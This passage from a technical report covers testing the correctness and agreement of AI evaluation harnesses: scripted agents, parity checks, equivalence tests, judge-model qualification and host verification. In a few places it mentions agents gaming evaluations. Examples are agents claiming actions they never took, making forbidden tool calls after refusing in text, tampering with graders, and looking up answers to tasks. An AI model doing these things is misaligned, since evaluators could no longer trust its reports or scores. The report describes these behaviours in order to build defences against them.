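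Other answer formats need their own test vectors. The developer who ported scBench to Inspect found that agents sometimes wrote a number as text ("6420" instead of 6420), and had to convert it the same way the original grader did. Capitalization in gene names raised a similar question.

Stored replies from real evaluations are also useful, especially those on which graders disagree. Masters and colleagues found that four graders disagreed about 274 of 5,064 stored BrowseComp answers. Each of those 274 answers would reveal a difference between these graders, compared with only about 5% of answers chosen at random.

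If a judge model does the grading, the tester can replace it with a script too. When the scripted judge replies "4 out of 5", the harness should record a 4. When it returns nothing, the harness should record a failed judgement instead of giving the model under test a zero. OpenAI's guide to its harness, which Spice AI's *build eval* reproduces, recommends including human labels with every evaluation that uses a judge model, so that the judge itself can be checked.

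### A scripted agent

For agents, the script is a fixed series of messages and tool calls. The tools can run in a fresh copy of the environment or return recorded results. Four short sessions cover faults that have already happened in real evaluations or easily could:

- The agent says it has booked a flight but never calls the booking tool. The harness should record a failure.
- The agent refuses a harmful request in its text but makes a forbidden tool call anyway. The harness should record unsafe behaviour.
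- The agent keeps working without finishing, under a limit of 100 steps. The harness should stop it after step 100 and record that it reached the limit. If the harness counts each message as a step, it will stop the agent after about 50.
- The agent does nothing. The harness should record a failure.

The last session is worth including, even though it may seem too easy. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that the customer-service benchmark τ-bench scored empty responses as successes.

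Unlike a real agent, a script can't adapt when the harness returns an unexpected error. It carries on to its next command, and the outcome may be wrong for reasons that are hard to trace. The suite should therefore specify the expected result of every tool call, so that the test stops at the first difference.

### From item results to a headline score

Suppose an evaluation of ten tasks ends with 6 passes, 3 failures and 1 timeout. Counting the timeout as a failure gives 6/10, or 60.0%, and leaving it out gives 6/9, or 66.7%. Either score can be correct, so the test vector has to specify how to score timeouts. It should also require the harness to report that one task timed out, so that a reader can work out the other score.

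A harness may need several of these vectors, because users can change how it treats failures. Inspect, for example, has one option to continue after a sample fails and another to score samples that end in an error. Each combination an evaluator might use needs its own expected result.

The suite also needs a test vector for averaging over subjects. If a model gets 8 of 10 questions right in one subject and 1 of 2 in another, its score is 75% averaged over questions but 65% averaged over subjects.

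Batzner and colleagues give a real example of two scores that differ only in the final division. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is $e^{L/N}$, where $L$ is the model's total prediction error on the text and $N$ is the text's length. On one standard text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if $N$ counts tokens and 8.79 if it counts words. A test vector would include $L$ and both counts, and specify which count to use.

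Testers need the records behind the scores to build such vectors from real evaluations. Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with each result. The card contains the recorded runs, the reporting rules used for each score and a list of what each rule leaves out. They have released 21 sets of records in or close to this form.

### The checks that ported benchmarks already have to pass

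The closest thing to a shared conformance test today is the parity check, which developers run when they move a benchmark to a new harness. Harbor, an open-source framework for testing agents, requires one for every benchmark added to it. Contributors had ported more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor by May 2026.

Before the parity check, the developer runs the benchmark's own reference solutions through the port, and every one should pass. This step has exposed many errors in the benchmarks themselves. Shi and colleagues report that SWE-Bench Pro had 15 invalid solutions among its 731 tasks and that its grader silently rejected any solution file that didn't end with a line break. The grading script of DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, needed 11 corrections before it gave full marks to the benchmark's own answers.

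Reference solutions test only whether a harness accepts correct work. A grader that passes everything would get a perfect result, so the suite also needs the agent that does nothing. Shi and colleagues warn that an agent can sometimes tamper with the grader when both run in the same container, and that reference solutions usually don't reveal this.

The parity check uses a live agent. Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* tells developers to use the same agent, model, prompts and settings with the original benchmark and the port. They start with 5 to 10 tasks, then do one full run on each side, and finally three full runs on each side. The port passes if the two ranges of scores overlap.

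Under this rule, a developer who does more runs is more likely to approve a faulty port. With three runs on each side, two identical versions will fail by chance 10% of the time, because two of the 20 equally likely ways to divide six scores between the sides leave the ranges completely separate. That false-alarm rate is tolerable, but the rule also passes ports that really are different. Suppose scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what Bjarnason and colleagues saw on SWE-bench Verified, and the port's true score is 3 points lower. The ranges will still overlap about 38% of the time with three runs on each side and about 62% of the time with five, because extra runs widen both ranges.

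Shi and colleagues describe a better criterion, under which the average scores should agree within their standard errors and extra runs make the test stricter. Harbor also has a good procedure for investigating a mismatch, in which the developer lists the tasks that only one version solved. If each version solved a similar number of these tasks, noise is the likely cause, but if one version solved nearly all of them, the port probably has an error.

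Parity checks can also be very small. The check for CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, used 10 of its 1,507 tasks. *RExBench* (Edwards) reports a check with two tasks and three runs, in which an agent solved one of the tasks in all three runs in Harbor and in two of three in the original. A check this small could detect only a drastic fault.

Even a larger check can miss a complete failure. Harbor's version of GAIA2, a benchmark of simulated apps, passed all 800 of its reference solutions and had a parity check on 100 tasks. Reviewers later examined four of its hardest tasks and found that in all four, the port never triggered the simulated events the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. The parity check probably missed this because it used the benchmark's own agent, while the later evaluations connected other agents through a separate interface. A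 scripted session through that interface would probably have exposed the fault.

Inspect Evals has become less strict. It used to expect baseline results for at least one leading model, so that reviewers could check whether a new implementation produced similar scores. It no longer accepts code for new evaluations and instead keeps a register of evaluations hosted in their authors' repositories. According to the project, each entry must point to an exact version of the code, and an AI reviewer checks that the task has a dataset and a scorer. Its guidance on validity and scoring is no longer mandatory, so an evaluation with a faulty scorer could be listed.

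### Version numbers and a shared format

A pass needs to be tied to a version, because a later change can invalidate it. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives every task a label such as 2-A. The number goes up when a change could make new scores not comparable with old ones, and the letter changes when users have to run the task differently.

In February 2026, for example, the label for MLE-Bench went from 3-A to 4-B, partly because the time limit for each sample rose to six minutes. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains that a newer model could score higher than an older one simply because it had more time. To compare the two models, evaluators can rerun the older model on the new version or test the newer model on the old version.

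Versioning depends on a contributor noticing that a change could affect scores. A known-answer suite could help, because maintainers could run it before and after every change and raise the version number if any answer differs. But identical answers wouldn't prove that scores are still comparable. For example, the suite would detect a new time limit only if it included a session that exceeds it.

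Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* treats results with the same task version number as comparable, but they may not be, because the number doesn't cover which company hosts the model, and that can also change a score.

To compare several harnesses, a tester also needs their results in one format. Every Eval Ever, the format that Batzner and colleagues used for their HELM reruns, has converters for HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, so a tester could write one program to check the results of all three. The project's validator checks that a record has the required fields and data types, so it will accept a correctly formatted record with a wrong score.

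### Planting bugs to test the suite

If a harness passes every vector, it may be correct, or the suite may be too weak to find its faults. Testers can tell these apart with mutation testing, a technique from software engineering. They make many copies of a passing harness, put one deliberate mistake in each, and run the suite on every copy. The share of faulty copies that fail at least one vector measures the suite's coverage.

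Here is how the eight replies to the bleach question would do against six planted bugs:

| Planted bug | Found by comparing scores | Found by comparing answers too |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only a reply that is a single letter | Yes | Yes |
| Takes the first letter if there are several | Yes | Yes |
| Counts a letter that follows "not" | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores the token limit | No | Yes |
| Cuts off the reply at the first line break | No | No |
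| Accepts lower-case letters | No | No |

The eight vectors find three of the six bugs if the tester compares only scores, and four if the tester also compares answers. Both missed bugs are realistic. RedSage-Bench's code, for example, stops replies at the first line break, which gave one model a score of zero. Two more vectors would find the missed bugs. One is a line break followed by "B", and the other is "It makes a toxic gas, so B", where a harness with the lower-case bug would count "a" as an answer too.

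The result depends heavily on which bugs the testers plant. If the people who wrote the vectors also choose the bugs, they will tend to choose ones that their vectors find. It would be better for someone else to choose the bugs from bug reports and lists of fixes. Bugs recently fixed in Inspect include a function that left out samples added during a run and a way for an agent's commands to bypass the transcript. Another good bug to copy is the one in the older harness that Li and colleagues wrote, which cut long prompts at the wrong end.

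Some planted bugs, such as code that removes spaces a second time, have no observable effect, and testers have to exclude them by hand. Even then, 100% coverage means only that the suite finds the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant, though a suite that hasn't been tested this way lacks even that evidence.

### What if the expected answer is wrong?

A shared suite could make harnesses agree on a mistake. For example, the first rule in the specification for the bleach question would wrongly count "A glass cleaner with ammonia in it will release it" as a choice of A, table salt.

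Real benchmarks have similar faults. Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, and the reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks as broken. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the grader checked for particular labels and log messages that were not in the instructions. If testers had taken their expected answers from the original code, every harness would have had to copy this behaviour to pass.

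Testers can reduce the risk of wrong expected answers by having several people independently work them out from the written specification. They can then run several independent harnesses and investigate every disagreement before publishing a test vector. This catches mistakes made by one person or program, but not mistakes they all share. All the BLAKE implementations in the SHA-3 competition had the same bug, and harness developers often copy each other's code.

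The suite therefore also needs a way to correct its answers. Every Eval Ever lets nobody alter a record after accepting it, and requires contributors to publish corrections and retractions openly. A test suite could do the same and record which version of the answers each harness passed. NIST did much the same after it found the wrong byte in its RSA tests.

Correcting an answer can break comparisons with older scores. One solution, suggested by Inspect Evals' *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks*, is to let users choose between scorers named "default" and "original". The suite could have separate test vectors for each, so evaluators could reproduce old results while using the corrected scorer for new ones.

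Publishing vectors makes errors easier to find. Hardly anyone will notice a bad text pattern inside a harness, but any English reader will see that something is wrong if a published table pairs a correct explanation about ammonia with the expected answer "A, table salt". This is a good reason to accept some risk of a shared error, as long as someone has the authority and time to fix it.

### Cheating and leaked questions

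A harness could pass a published suite by storing the answers. Most open-source maintainers have little reason to do this, but a company that wants a certificate for its own harness might. Honest developers can get a similar result by accident if they adjust a text pattern until it handles the eight listed replies correctly, without checking it on others.

The usual defence in cryptography is to generate new inputs for every test, and a harness suite can do this for multiple-choice replies. A program first picks the imaginary model's answer, then writes a reply that expresses it. With 4 possible correct letters, 4 chosen letters, 10 answer formats and 20 surrounding sentences, it could produce 3,200 different test vectors. Because the program picks the answer first, the tester knows the expected result without running another harness, which makes the suite less dependent on a reference implementation.

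Some tests don't need an expected answer. If the tester swaps the labels of two options and makes the same swap in the answer key and the reply, the score shouldn't change. Shuffling the item results shouldn't change the average either.

But generated replies are more regular than real ones. A program written to produce ten answer formats will miss the new formats that keep appearing in replies from new models, so somebody would have to keep adding real replies from recent evaluations. Replies to harmful requests are even harder to include, because people have to decide what score each one should get.

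Publishing vectors can also spoil a benchmark, because developers may train models on the published questions. Most of the suite can use invented items like the bleach question instead, since the later layers test the harness's rules, whatever the question. Only the prompt layer needs real items, to check that the harness loads them correctly. For a secret benchmark, the testers could publish just the hash of each expected prompt, but a developer whose harness failed would then have to ask the benchmark's owner for help finding the mistake.

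Reference solutions for agent tasks are riskier to publish, because an agent may find them during the test. Shi and colleagues found that an agent with open internet access can use a task's identifier to look up the answer in the public dataset. It can also read the answer if someone has left the file in its working environment. Harbor's reviewers now accept a port only after its developers fix such problems, for example by restricting the network or hiding the identifiers.

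## How can agreement be tested when outputs vary from run to run?

A scripted model lets a tester demand identical results, but it removes much of what varies in a real evaluation, including the serving software, the model's randomness and the judge. Testers have to run live models to check those, and two correct harnesses can then get different scores.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

At temperature zero a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that a large Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as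 "New York City", and further differences followed.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order in which they are added can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so one user's reply depends on how busy the server is. The rounding usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text that follows. Thinking Machines Lab shows that the common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable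 order, is mostly wrong, because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result every time.

The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new software was slower: a test load that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of their two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for running models, has since built on this work.

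If two harnesses send the same request to a deterministic server, they must get the same reply, so a different reply means that the requests differed. But different chips or software versions can still round differently, and an evaluator testing a closed model can't choose how the provider runs it. A repeatable reply is also only one of many the model could have given, so it doesn't show how much the score would vary if replies weren't fixed.

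### How much does the serving software matter?

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three small models on six benchmarks in five ways. Their baseline called Hugging Face's software directly. They compared it with Hugging Face's own wrapper (called a pipeline), LangChain, which adds another layer to that wrapper, and two separate programs, vLLM and Ollama. With random sampling turned off, these were the average differences from the baseline, in points:

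| Model | Pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

LangChain used the same weights and underlying code as the baseline, so the researchers attribute its 4.9-point difference to how it handles prompts. Ollama uses both a converted copy of the weights and its own tokenizer, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

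vLLM's 2.5-point difference on Qwen, which Masoudian and colleagues attribute to rounding, may instead come from the repetition penalty, a setting that discourages a model from reusing words. They don't include it in the settings they list for this test. By default, Hugging Face's software applies a penalty of 1.1 to Qwen and none to the other two models, while vLLM applies none to any. When the researchers set the penalty to 1.1 everywhere, Qwen's average difference on factual benchmarks, across all the alternatives, fell from 1.7 points to 0.7, even though they had also turned on random sampling.

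Default settings made the differences larger. vLLM stopped replies after 16 tokens and Hugging Face's software after 20, while Ollama had no limit. The researchers estimate that the choice of software alone accounted for 39% of the variance under the defaults. Sampling and the different default settings accounted for the rest, so evaluators can remove much of the variance by fixing every setting.

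Average scores also hid many changes to individual answers. For Llama, the marks changed on more than 5% of MMLU items in 14 of the 16 combinations of software and settings. On one social-bias benchmark, as many as 48% of the marks changed. For Gemma, the share never exceeded 13%. These are very small models, and larger ones may not be equally sensitive.

### Twenty-three runs of one evaluation

LiveMCPBench is a benchmark of 95 tasks in which an agent has to find and use the right software tools. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) ran it 23 times with the same model and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

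The 18.9-point range makes the problem look a little worse than it is, because a range tends to grow with the number of runs. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two random runs would differ by about 6 points on average, which is still more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

The spread is larger than independent luck on each task would easily produce. If every task had the same 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be

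$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points},$$

and it would be smaller if some tasks were easy and others hard, as they surely are. Something may therefore have affected many tasks at once in some runs, such as a tool that was temporarily unavailable, though 23 runs are too few to be sure.

The grader adds its own variation. For every task in every run, a language model writes a new list of criteria and then grades the agent against it. The benchmark includes human-written steps, but the harness uses them only when the model fails to produce a list. Vaghasiya and colleagues didn't measure how much of the spread came from the agent and how much from the grader. They suggest saving a set of agent runs and grading them repeatedly, both with fixed criteria and with new criteria each time.

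### Testing for agreement instead of difference

Suppose harnesses A and B run the same 300 items on the same model. Twenty items are marked correct only under A and 10 only under B, so A's score is 3.3 points higher. The usual paired test finds no significant difference (p ≈ 0.07), but this doesn't show that the harnesses agree, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 6.9 points. With fewer items, a tester would be more likely to find no significant difference. METR found none for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the model's time horizon had changed by a third.

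*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that an equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester starts by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as the equivalence margin and needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST).

For each item, subtract B's mark from A's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. Let $\hat d$ be the average of these differences over $n$ items and $p_d$ the share of items with different marks. When $\hat d$ is small, its standard error is approximately

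$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_d}{n}}.$$

For a margin $m$, the harnesses pass at the 5% level if

$$\frac{\hat d + m}{SE} > 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\hat d - m}{SE} < -1.645.$$

The left-hand test rules out A scoring $m$ or more below B, and the right-hand test rules out A scoring $m$ or more above B. Both must succeed, which means the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between $-m$ and $+m$.

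With 300 items and 10% marked differently, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.10/300}$, or 1.8 points, so the 90% interval extends 3.0 points either side of the observed difference. It can't fit inside a 2-point margin even if the two scores are identical. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the tester needs

$$n = p_d\left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{m}\right)^2 = 0.10\left(\frac{2.927}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}100 \text{ items}.$$

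The 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failing on each side. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives tables of required sample sizes based on a similar formula, but with 0.842 in place of 1.282. Using 0.842 here would give about 1,550 items, and two identical harnesses would pass only 60% of the time. For 80% power, the sample sizes in Singh's tables need to be about 1.4 times as large.

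| Equivalence margin | 5% of items marked differently | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4,300 | 8,600 | 17,100 |
| 2 points | 1,100 | 2,100 | 4,300 |
| 3 points | 480 | 950 | 1,900 |
| 5 points | 170 | 340 | 690 |

These numbers apply when the true difference is zero. If it is 1 point and the margin is 2, the tester needs about 6,200 items at 10% disagreement, because the gap between the true difference and the margin shrinks from 2 points to 1.

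Both harnesses should run the same items. If each ran a separate random sample and the model's accuracy was 80%, a 2-point margin would take about 6,900 items per harness instead of 2,100.

Passing the test shows only that the average scores are close. In an example from Singh, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems but got different results on 17.7% of them. Testers should therefore report both the difference in scores and the share of items marked differently.

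### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin can decide whether two sets of results count as equivalent. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, compared 15 pairs of test conditions. Only 3 pairs counted as equivalent with a 5-point margin, but all 15 did with a 10-point margin.

Researchers justify their margins in different ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a 5-point margin because the groups of models it compares are 30 to 48 points apart, and it also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. The translation study uses a 3-point margin on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that.

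For a harness, it makes more sense to set the margin according to the decision that depends on the score. If a company requires a 90% refusal rate and expects its model to score about 92%, a difference of 2 points could change the outcome, so the margin has to be below 2 points. If a buyer compares two models whose scores are 4 points apart, the margin again has to be below 2 points, because one model's score could rise by the margin while the other's falls by the same amount.

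Testers shouldn't choose a 5-point margin just because they have only 300 items. If the decision needs a 2-point margin and the benchmark is too small to test it, they should report the result as "undecided". Researchers don't always set the margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had stated a margin.

### More runs or more items?

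When a benchmark is small, running it several times looks like an easy way to get more data. Whether this works depends on where the variation comes from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from using one set of questions rather than another. If each item runs $K$ times, the standard error of the difference between two harnesses is

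$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{prediction}}/K}{n}}.$$

More runs reduce only the prediction noise. Suppose that in the 300-item example, half of the 0.10 variance comes from chance between runs and half from items that the harnesses consistently treat differently. With an unlimited number of runs, the standard error would fall from 1.8 points to 1.3, but the 90% interval would still extend 2.1 points on either side, which is too wide to establish agreement within a 2-point margin.

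Counting seven runs of 300 items as 2,100 items would also be a mistake. In this example, it gives a standard error of 0.7 points instead of the correct 1.4.

Reruns are still worth doing. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when both models answered the same questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, comparing models on the same problems and averaging over runs reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

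Data noise also doesn't matter if the claim is only about a fixed set of questions. A tester who runs all 198 items of GPQA-Diamond many times can show that two harnesses agree on that benchmark. The tester needs more or different items to show that the harnesses would agree on other questions, or on a full benchmark after running only a sample of it.

### How often do judges disagree with people?

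A judge model needs its own test, because harnesses that share a judge also share its mistakes. In the third joint exercise, the institutes gave two judges records of agents handling tasks that involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information, and people labelled the same records. According to Seah and colleagues, the large closed judge disagreed with people on about 23% of records on average, with a range of 15% to 36% across languages. The smaller open judge disagreed on about 28%, with a range of 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

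The judges were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Some agents started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. In another case, a judge noted that the agent had begun the task but still recorded it as an "outright refusal".

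The human labels were sometimes uncertain too. Seah and colleagues report that people disagreed about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

Graders that use fixed rules also make errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts check the official verdicts on four tool-use benchmarks. The error rates were 13.5% and 30.5% for the two benchmarks with judge models, and 9.8% and 20.0% for the two that rely mainly on fixed checks. The tasks and models differed, so these figures don't show which kind of grader is better.

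An overall disagreement rate can also be misleading. These two invented judges disagree with people equally often on an agent that behaves safely in 46% of runs:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs it passes | 38% | 20% |
| Safe runs it fails | 5% | 26% |
| Overall disagreement with people | 23% | 23% |
| Reported score when the true safe rate is 46% | 64% | 45% |
| Reported score when the true safe rate is 80% | 84% | 63% |

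Judge Y looks accurate on the first agent only because its mistakes nearly cancel out. On the safer agent, it is 17 points too low. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them. If $s$ is the share of safe runs that a judge passes and $f$ the share of unsafe runs that it passes, then

$$\text{true safe rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{s - f}.$$

This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new agent as on the labelled examples, and they may differ if the agent writes in a different style.

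### Qualifying a judge

An evaluator could require every judge to pass a test on a fixed set of human-labelled outputs:

1. Collect outputs from several models in every language the evaluation uses, with plenty of borderline cases such as partial compliance.
2. Have at least two people label each output independently, then settle their disagreements. Keep the original labels to show how often people disagreed.
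3. Use some of the outputs to improve the judge's prompt and set the rest aside. In the joint exercise, the first prompt listed only ways to fail, and the institutes had to rewrite it.
4. Run the judge several times on the outputs set aside. Count the unsafe outputs it passes and the safe outputs it fails separately, for each language and type of risk.
5. Accept the judge only if both error rates are below limits chosen in advance.

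The labelled set has to be fairly large. If a judge correctly fails all 30 unsafe outputs in a test, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 300 unsafe outputs and no mistakes, that limit falls to about 1%. Labelling is also slow. The three experts who checked the tool-use benchmarks spent 89 hours on 496 tasks, or about 11 minutes per task.

The limits should account for how well people agree with each other. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models with people's votes on which of two replies was better. After correcting for chance, agreement was between 0.08 and 0.17, and the researchers reached only 0.2 when they labelled 200 examples themselves. People should agree more often about safety if the rubric is clear. If they don't, the rubric needs work before anyone uses it to test a judge.

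A pass applies only to the judge version, prompt and settings that were tested. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that companies can update closed models without notice or withdraw them. For example, three well-known benchmarks used GPT-4o, which OpenAI is retiring. An evaluator can detect an unannounced update by regularly sending the judge the same labelled outputs and using a paired equivalence test to compare its verdicts with the earlier ones.

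Before a judge model is retired, the evaluator should qualify its replacement and have both grade the same outputs. If the results aren't equivalent, the replacement has to regrade older models' outputs before anyone compares those models with new ones. This is possible only if the evaluator kept the outputs and not just the scores.

Evaluators can keep a copy of an open-weight judge, so they can still use it if its developer withdraws it. Such a judge need not be worse than the alternatives. In JudgeArena, the open model Gemma 4 31B tied for the highest agreement with people and was the cheapest judge. Evaluators still have to keep the software that runs the judge unchanged, since changing it can alter the verdicts.

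### Open models as reference samples

Open-weight models can also serve as reference samples for the whole evaluation, like water with a measured amount of lead in a proficiency test. Each laboratory downloads the same weights, confirms with a hash that the files are identical, runs the model through its own harness, and compares the result with an established score. Unlike testing with a scripted model, this also tests the serving software.

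The comparison is less certain than it is for lead because nobody knows a model's true score. The established score is only what careful laboratories got with a particular procedure. Those laboratories would need to publish the procedure and their result for every item so that others could run a paired test.

Testing agreement requires more than one reference model. The old version of lm-evaluation-harness lowered the MMLU scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones, so the error might not have shown up in the score of a mid-range model. A useful set would include a weak model, a strong one, one that reasons at length before answering and one that tends to ignore formatting instructions. For a safety benchmark, it should also include models that refuse often and models that rarely do.

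### The K2 Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi K2 models, runs a conformance check on companies that host them. It built the check after users reported that the models' tool calls were much less reliable with some hosts than with others. The company sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from its own service, according to its *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

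It measures two things. Trigger similarity is an F1 score for whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does on the official service. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that have the required format. These are some of the results for one version of K2 in November 2025:

| Host | Trigger similarity | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (reference) | – | 1,274 | 100% |
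| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

The two measures detect different faults. Groq's tool calls all had the right format, but the model often made them on different requests. Together's host had the opposite problem.

Moonshot AI based the pass mark on repeated runs of its own service, which would have failed a test that required identical behaviour. Those runs averaged 84% trigger similarity, with a low of 82.7%, so the company accepts anything above 80%. For the more variable K2 Thinking model, the average was 76% and the pass mark is 73%.

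The check has helped developers find faults. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running K2 on vLLM and getting 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on the official service. There were three causes:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, because K2's configuration didn't declare the relevant setting in a way that vLLM recognised.
- It turned empty messages into a piece of code, which then appeared in the prompt.
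- It discarded tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the expected format.

After fixes to K2's configuration, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot AI's service prevents these with an extra program that restricts what the model can write, so a host without that program could run the weights correctly and still score lower.

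Moonshot AI released a broader version with its K2.6 model in 2026. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks. The first is whether the host applies the right settings, since wrong settings had caused many of the earlier complaints. Another uses competition mathematics problems with very long answers, because memory faults and the effects of compressed weights may not show up in short ones. Moonshot AI publishes reference scores with the temperature and token limit for each, and lets hosts test their systems before a model's release. The full process takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

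The verifier has some weaknesses as a model for testing harnesses. Moonshot AI chose the pass marks by judgement and doesn't report a confidence interval for each host, so a host just below the mark may have failed by chance. Half of the original requests are public, which lets hosts tune their systems to them. Moonshot AI also sells access to the same models, so it is grading its competitors. But outsiders can repeat part of the check with EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, which runs the 2,000 public requests for K2 Thinking against any host and compares the responses with Moonshot AI's published ones.

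## Which documented discrepancies would these tests have caught?

A harness can fail a test only if someone has decided what it should do, so the table uses three verdicts. "Caught" means a harness would have failed under a rule that hardly anyone would dispute. "Only if specified" means a harness would have failed only once someone had specified a step the benchmark left open. "Not caught" means every harness could have passed and the scores would still have differed.

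| Discrepancy | Size | Class of cause | Test that would expose it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU in 2023 | 14.9 points for LLaMA-65B | Unstated choice | Option probabilities where the best letter and the best full answer differ | Only if specified |
| GSM8K, answer parsing | Part of 6.3 points | Coding error | Recorded replies in many number formats | Caught |
| GSM8K, token limit | Part of the same 6.3 points | Unstated choice | Settings in the captured request | Only if specified |
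| SQuAD 2.0 prompts | 9.4 points | Deliberate difference | Captured prompts, which would only label it | Not caught |
| TruthfulQA in three packages | 21.7 points | Unstated choice, cause not isolated | Captured prompts and option probabilities | Only if specified |
| BBQ in two packages | 22.7 points | Unstated choice, cause not isolated | Captured prompts and option probabilities | Only if specified |
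| XSTest orderings | All 6 orders of three models | Unstated choice | Captured prompts and settings | Only if specified |
| HELM's mismatched examples | No overlap between two sets of 1,000 | Coding error | List of selected items | Caught |
| HELM's empty completions | Zero instead of a low score | Serving difference | Recorded reply that starts with a line break | Only if specified |
| METR's two affected models | Time horizons 35% and 17% lower in Inspect | Deliberate difference, suspected | None; a paired live test only measures it | Not caught |
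| τ-bench grading | 16.9 points | Unstated choice | Scripted session that reaches the right state by unexpected calls | Only if specified |
| MLE-Bench definition of a pass | 20.9 points | Unstated choice | Result list with and without gold medals | Only if specified |
| SWE-bench missing patches | 2.3 points of a 15.6-point gap | Unstated choice | Result list with missing patches | Only if specified |
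| Machine resource limits | 6 points | Serving difference | Scripted session that needs all the promised memory | Only if specified |
| Inference software | Up to 5.5 points on average | Serving difference | Captured tokens and settings, then an open reference model | Only if specified |
| LiveMCPBench reruns | 18.9 points | Chance variation | None; repeated runs only measure it | Not caught |

### The two clear catches

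Every GSM8K answer is a number, so a harness that gives no credit for the right final number is clearly faulty. Testing Singapore's parser on recorded replies could have exposed this fault before anyone ran the model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute names output parsing and token limits as the causes of the 6.3-point gap but gives only one corrected score, so the parser could account for most of the gap or very little of it. The institute also doesn't describe the replies that the parser misread. If they had an unusual format, such as a number in bold or with a currency sign, a suite of plainly worded replies would have missed the fault.

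A harness that sends the token limit its user set is working properly, however low that limit is. But if the benchmark required a limit of at least 1,024 tokens, the harness would fail because the captured request would show a smaller number. A weaker rule, requiring the harness to report how many replies reached the limit, would also have helped, and nobody would have had to choose a minimum. Singapore's staff would have known from a high count to check the limit.

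After the fix, the UK's score was still 1.6 points below the US's. The institutes described the results as aligned but didn't state an equivalence margin, so a reader can't tell how large a gap they would have accepted.

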